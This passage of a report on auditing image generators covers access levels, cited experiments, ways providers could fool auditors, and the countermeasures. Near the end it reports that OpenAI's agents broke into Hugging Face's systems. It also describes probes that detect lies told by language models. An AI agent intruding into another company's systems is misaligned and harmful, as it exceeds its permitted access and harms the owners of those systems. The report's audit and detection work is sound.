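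Collecting pictures from consumer apps is the hardest function to build lawfully. A browser extension could save each prompt and picture as a person works, but Midjourney's ban on automated tools may cover that, so the extension's developers would need permission first. An upload page is safer because the auditor would type the prompts into the app by hand, save the pictures in the normal way and add them to the tool with the date and any refusals. The auditor could then use Vipera's charts or ViBEx's scores on pictures from any app. The upload page still couldn't record revised prompts, model versions or reasons for refusal that the app doesn't show, and only the provider can supply those.

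## How much access an audit needs

Researchers and providers disagree about how much providers should open up, partly because they often have different audit questions in mind.

### The dispute

Most independent audits of commercial systems rely on black-box access, where the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes three other kinds. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as some of the numbers a model calculates while producing an output. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers information about the model, such as its training data and the provider's own test results.

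Casper and colleagues give several reasons why black-box access falls short. An auditor can't try every input, so the findings depend on which ones the auditor thinks to test. A provider that knows the test inputs can correct the outputs for those inputs without fixing the underlying problem. The auditor also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a generator never returns a violent picture, for example, the image model may be unable to make one, or a filter may be blocking them.

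The point about separate parts is the strongest one for image generators, because so much processing happens between the prompt and the picture. The case for looking inside the image model is weaker. Casper and colleagues draw mostly on work with classifiers and language models, where internal access makes rare failures easier to find, and the evidence for image models is mixed. On some generators, BGPS, the search method that uses an image model's internal activity, did better than a simple instruction to a language model, but on others it did worse.

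Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should get. It reveals no code or data, and the same test still works after the provider changes the model. It also shows how the system actually behaves, whereas a skewed training set doesn't prove that the system draws skewed pictures. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and they want more access for some audits. But they think auditors often don't need full access to everything behind a model.

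Providers resist deeper access because it could expose trade secrets and private information. They also have reason to worry about misuse, since researchers have used ordinary API access to extract training data, train copies of models and get around safeguards. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors don't need to take the model away. They could run tests on the provider's servers through a special API, or work in a secure room on site, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality contracts would cover what they learn. This is a good answer to the fear of leaks, although Casper and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to build an API that is both flexible and secure. They also mention that providers may resist because a deeper audit could find faults that damage the company's reputation or get it sued, and these measures don't remove that motive.

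### What Goyal, Cen and Ho measured

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports experiments on how much access helps an auditor, and whether having more of one resource can make up for having less of another. The researchers varied three resources: access to the model's internals, the number of queries, and computing power. In each experiment, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job and measured how well it did with each combination.

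| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models (24 to 72 billion parameters) |
| Access, from least to most | Yes/no answer, raw score, three hidden layers | Yes/no answer, raw score, three hidden layers | Text, word probabilities, hidden layers at six depths |
| Queries | 4–100 per estimate | 1–1,400 per model | 100–3,000 example replies per model |
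| Size of the probe, in parameters | 500–200,000 | 500–100,000 | About 1,200–30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and computing power | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

(A hidden layer is one of the stages of calculation between a network's input and its output.)

In the first experiment, each classifier gave a yes or no based on five numbers, one of which indicated group membership. The probe had to estimate the gap between the two groups' rates of "yes". More queries reduced its average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, as long as the probe was fairly large. A larger probe reduced the error by 2 to 10 points, and access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3. Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so it can be calculated from the outputs alone. The benefit of access itself may be even smaller, because each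 new level of access also added a section to the probe, which gave it more computing power.

In the second experiment, the developer sometimes cheated by answering a query with the model's response to a similar input, chosen so that the answer flipped. Goyal and colleagues measured how often the probe rated a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, which would be 0.50 by guessing. With only the yes/no answers, this rate stayed at about 0.50 however many queries the probe had. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05.

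Those gains bring the average to about 0.69. Access was therefore essential, but an average probe with full access would still score the honest answer as more suspicious in nearly a third of such pairs. A probe that unreliable can't justify accusing a company on the basis of one answer.

In the third experiment, the probe classified whether a language model's reply was a lie. It scored 0.90 with 3,000 example replies and no access to hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 examples and access to one hidden layer. With both the layer and the 3,000 examples, it scored 0.98. Access to further layers added almost nothing on average. The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most examples, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For some kinds of lies, more access made the results worse.

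None of the audited models generates images, so applying these results to image generators is an inference. The inference seems safe for the first experiment, since estimating the share of men in pictures of lawyers also means averaging outputs. An auditor who wants a better estimate should ask for more pictures before asking for the model's weights. "Computing power" is harder to apply to image audits because it meant the size of the probe, and the nearest equivalent is probably a better labelling model.

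The second result suggests that finished pictures alone may not reveal a manipulated audit. But the exact numbers are unlikely to apply to a system like ChatGPT. The team trained those probes on about a thousand similar classifiers for which it knew the right answers, and auditors have no comparable set of models for ChatGPT.

### Letting the provider run the test

An alternative to giving auditors access is for the provider to run the test and hand over the records. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, propose this for testing the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the text steers the picture. A model can look balanced at one scale and skewed at another, and testing many scales directly takes a lot of pictures. Their method works as follows:

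1. The prompt, scales and other settings are fixed in advance.
2. The provider generates pictures from 1,000 seeds at each of six scales and hands over the full record of every run, including the half-finished pictures from all 50 rounds of noise removal.
3. The auditor checks that the records follow the agreed procedure. CLIP, the model that compares text with pictures, then gives every half-finished picture a score from 0 (feminine) to 1 (masculine).
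4. The auditor trains a small network on 800 of the seeds to predict how the score changes from round to round at a given scale.
5. The auditor tests the network on the other 200 seeds and then uses it to simulate scores at scales that the provider did not run.

The result is the largest fairness gap at any of the tested scales:

fairness gap = |average masculine score − 0.5|

Rahman and colleagues set the acceptable gap at 0.10. They tried the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on the same model with StayFair, an add-on meant to keep results balanced at every scale. No outside provider took part. The table gives their 90% confidence intervals:

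| Prompt | Standard model | With StayFair |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.367–0.468, fails | 0.162–0.263, fails |
| Librarian | 0.405–0.506, fails | 0.338–0.439, fails |
| Scientist | 0.068–0.168, inconclusive | 0.041–0.142, inconclusive |

The lawyers were mostly masculine and the librarians mostly feminine. StayFair helped a lot with the lawyers but only a little with the librarians.

To check the simulation, the team compared it with real runs of the standard model at eight scales that the network had not seen in training. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the two sets of scores were no further apart than two samples of real pictures might be. A perfect simulation would fail this check about once in 24, so six mismatches point to real errors in the simulation. The confidence intervals do not include these errors, but all four audit failures remain when the largest error measured for each prompt is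 subtracted from the lower end of its interval. The lawyer prompt with StayFair would fail only narrowly, at 0.106 against a limit of 0.10.

Simulating scores saves less time than its speed suggests, because real pictures have to be made first. Simulating one score took 0.259 seconds, compared with 5.035 seconds for making and scoring a real picture, so the simulation was 19.4 times as fast. For one prompt, at 5.035 seconds per picture, the six scales took about 8.4 hours and the checking runs 2.2 hours. Simulating 8,000 scores took another 0.6 hours. The total was 11.2 hours, the same as making and scoring 8,000 real pictures would take. That total doesn't include training the network or scoring the half-finished pictures.

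The method saves time only if the auditor needs many more scores for the same prompt. Each additional 1,000 scores takes about 4 minutes instead of 84. The method also moves most of the work to the provider, which helps an auditor with little money. An auditor has no reason to use it on a product with one fixed guidance scale.

### Checking the provider's evidence

The main weakness is that the provider produces the evidence about itself. Suppose a model draws men in 75% of its pictures of lawyers. If the provider secretly makes 2,000 of these pictures, about 1,500 will be of men and 500 of women. It can then submit 500 of each as its 1,000 runs, and the model will look balanced to the auditor even though every picture is genuine. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) cites earlier research showing that this kind of selection can fool auditors.

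By choosing the seeds, an auditor can stop a provider from looking for favourable ones or leaving out a bad run unnoticed. The auditor would reveal the list of seeds only after the provider had committed to one model by publishing the digital fingerprint of its file. *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* (2026) describes a technique that could produce the list. It calculates each seed from an identifier and the generation settings with a keyed hash, a function whose results are unpredictable to anyone without the key. The technique is meant to prove who made a picture, but an auditor could keep the key secret until the provider had committed to a model, then publish it so that anyone could check the seeds.

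The provider could still edit the records. To catch this, the auditor could pick some at random and watch the provider rerun them from their seeds, allowing for small differences between machines. If the provider had altered 5% of the records, 60 reruns would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered record. If it had altered 1%, the auditor would need about 300 reruns for the same chance.

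Cryptography might eventually replace the supervised reruns. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a model carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the model's weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) demonstrates such proofs for a large language model. *ZK-WAGON* (2025) applies them to image generators and ties each proof to the finished picture. Its proofs cover only selected layers, so changes in the other layers could go undetected.

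Even perfect proofs that the records came from the model the provider submitted would not show that customers get the same model.

### Is the tested system the one that users get?

A provider could show auditors a fair system and give everyone else a different one, a practice known as fairwashing. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues show in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) that an auditor who sees only the provider's audit channel can't detect this, however many queries they send, as long as the false answers look like those of a fair system. They note that researchers found large differences between TikTok's official API and its public interface during the 2024 European elections. Such differences can also come from mistakes, so they don't prove that TikTok intended to deceive.

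Their solution is to compare the audit channel with a second source that the provider doesn't control. The two sources don't have to match perfectly, provided the auditor knows how often they disagree when the provider is honest. In a test on census data, the auditor guessed people's gender from their names and was right 94.2% of the time. With 127 cross-checks, an honest provider would produce about 7 mismatches, and one that had changed a tenth of its answers would produce about 19. In the team's own experiment, cross-checking 127 of 750 queries detected manipulation 70% of the time.

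For an image generator, the second source could be a few ordinary customer accounts. The auditor could send 20 prompts 20 times each through both the audit channel and these accounts, then compare the two sets of 400 pictures. The margin of error for the difference in the overall share of men would be about 7 points. If the customer accounts used OpenAI's ordinary API, their pictures would cost about $21 at medium quality. Testing the app instead might mean typing 400 prompts by hand.

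The auditor also needs to know how much two ordinary accounts differ from each other. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that this baseline must not come from the provider, which could exaggerate the normal difference to hide its manipulation.

The provider must not be able to recognise the auditor's customer accounts. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines how sellers of language models could substitute another model without being detected, for example by spotting test queries or making the substitution for only some requests. An image provider could do the same. An auditor should therefore spread the comparison over several weeks and mix the test prompts with everyday ones.

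Pictures may also carry traces of the model that made them. *FARE* (Yao and Juarez, 2026) trains a detector on 100,000 pictures from an approved generator and uses another 10,000 to set its threshold. The detector cuts each picture into small squares, suppresses the visible content and looks for faint patterns left by the generator. With the threshold set to falsely flag 1% of the approved generator's pictures, it caught over 99% of swaps to a different family of models and 93% of swaps between versions of Stable Diffusion. It caught 81% of pictures when Stable Diffusion 2.1 ran half as many denoising rounds, a change a provider might make to save money.

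FARE depends on the provider being honest when the auditor collects the first pictures. Yao and Juarez have not tested it on a commercial API or with prompt rewriting or safety filters. Because it ignores what a picture shows, it would probably miss a new prompt rewriter that made every lawyer in the pictures a man. It's also expensive to set up. At OpenAI's medium price, 110,000 pictures would cost $5,830, and the auditor would have to buy a new set for each version.

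*Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less demanding check, which uses prompts designed to lie on the border between two ideas for one particular model. One prompt made the Openjourney model switch between blueberries and unrelated portraits, while the other models always produced blueberries. A customer makes ten pictures and checks whether the results are as unstable as the claimed model's should be. The average accuracy was 96% on five open models, but the figures are consistent with only 25 decisions, one of them wrong.

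Only someone with full access to the model can create these prompts, so the auditor would rely on the model's owner for them. That works when the owner wants to catch a dishonest reseller, but not when the owner is being audited. The prompts also end in a string of odd characters, which a prompt rewriter would probably remove.

### Matching the question to the access

Much of the dispute goes away once the auditor says what the audit is meant to find out. The table gives the least access that could answer each question:

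| Question | Least access needed |
|---|---|
| How often does this prompt produce a man? | Pictures and refusals from one known version |
| Do app users get the same results? | The same, plus pictures from ordinary app accounts |
| What does the rewriter add? | Original and revised prompts |
| Does the rewriting change who appears? | A way to turn rewriting off |
| Which stage refuses requests, and for which groups? | The stage and broad reason for each refusal |
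| Could the image model make forbidden pictures if a filter failed? | The image model without its filters, under supervision and within the law |
| Which part of the image model causes a skew? | The model's internals |
| Did the skew start in the training pictures? | The training data, or a random sample of it |
| How many such pictures do users receive? | Usage records, or a random sample of users' pictures |
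| Did the provider know about the problem? | Internal documents and test results |

The first five questions cover most of the published work on bias in image generators, and none requires the model's weights. For these questions, auditors mainly lack information about the steps around the image model. Casper and colleagues are right that auditors with only black-box access can't separate those steps, but a provider could fix this without giving access to the model's internals.

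An experiment can sometimes replace part of the missing access. Urman and colleagues did this by testing prompt rewriting on open models, but their test couldn't show how large the effect was in OpenAI's own pictures.

### A research interface

The specification below is a synthesis, not an existing standard. It combines features that earlier audits lacked with the checks described above.

| Feature | What the provider would supply | Cost to the provider | Main risk, and how to limit it |
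|---|---|---|---|
| Batch requests | Thousands of pictures per project, with a fresh rewrite for each | Low if auditors pay and the jobs run at quiet times | Copying the model; limit each project's total |
| Pinned versions | One label for the image model, rewriter, filters and settings together | High, because old versions need machines | Old filters have known holes; restrict access to registered projects |
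| Seeds | A seed for each picture, which the auditor can set | Low for most diffusion models | Small |
| Prompts | The original and revised text, and a switch for the rewriter | Very low | Reveals how the rewriter works; agree on confidentiality for the details |
| Refusals | The stage and a broad reason | Low | Helps people get around filters; leave out exact scores and delay the reasons |
| Archive | Every lawful picture and its record, for several years | Low | Personal data and illegal images; exclude them |
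| Check against the public product | The same version label in the app, and permission to compare ordinary accounts | Low | Reveals unannounced experiments; let the provider explain differences |

For each request, the auditor would get one record containing the version label, the time, both prompts, the seed, the settings, and either the picture's fingerprint or the refusal details. Others could use the fingerprint to confirm that an archived picture is unchanged.

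Pinned versions are the hardest item to get because they tie up expensive chips. A provider could reduce the cost by running old versions only at night and on a few machines, since an audit doesn't need instant answers. Keeping them for a year after retirement would give other researchers time to repeat a published test. If that is too expensive, the provider could keep only the old rewriter and filters, which are usually much smaller than the image model.

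Disclosing the reasons for refusals carries the clearest risk of misuse, because people can use them to adjust a prompt until it passes. If the interface returned the reasons only after a batch had finished, each attempt could take a day. This delay would barely affect an audit, because its prompts are fixed in advance. The added risk is also small at OpenAI, whose error messages already often include the stage of the refusal and a broad category.

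Letting auditors turn off the rewriter needs more care because rewriting can be a safety measure, as when DALL-E 3 replaced a politician's name with a general description. The filters should therefore stay on when the rewriter is off. The provider could also exclude prompts that name real people, but auditors could not then test that safeguard.

The risk of copying is a weaker objection to an audit of only 15,000 pictures. A competitor might use them to imitate a particular style, but they are far too few to train a general image model from scratch. Providers already sell that many pictures to ordinary customers.

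The permission to compare ordinary accounts is important because, without it, the provider would control everything the auditor sees, and the interface would have the weakness that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe. The provider should not know which accounts the auditor uses, so its safe harbor would have to protect those accounts without the provider having a list of them. One solution is for a university or another trusted body to hold the list and release it only if the provider suspends one of the accounts.

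A much smaller group working on the provider's premises could examine questions about the image model's internals. Such visits can give auditors deep access but little independence. Goyal and colleagues report that after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

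A provider that doesn't want to build the whole interface could start with the version label, the revised prompts and the refusal stages. Its systems must already handle this information to process a request, so supplying it would take little extra work. An auditor could then tell whether a change in the results came with a new version, what the rewriter had added and where requests had failed. Seeds are less urgent, because an auditor can estimate frequencies without them.
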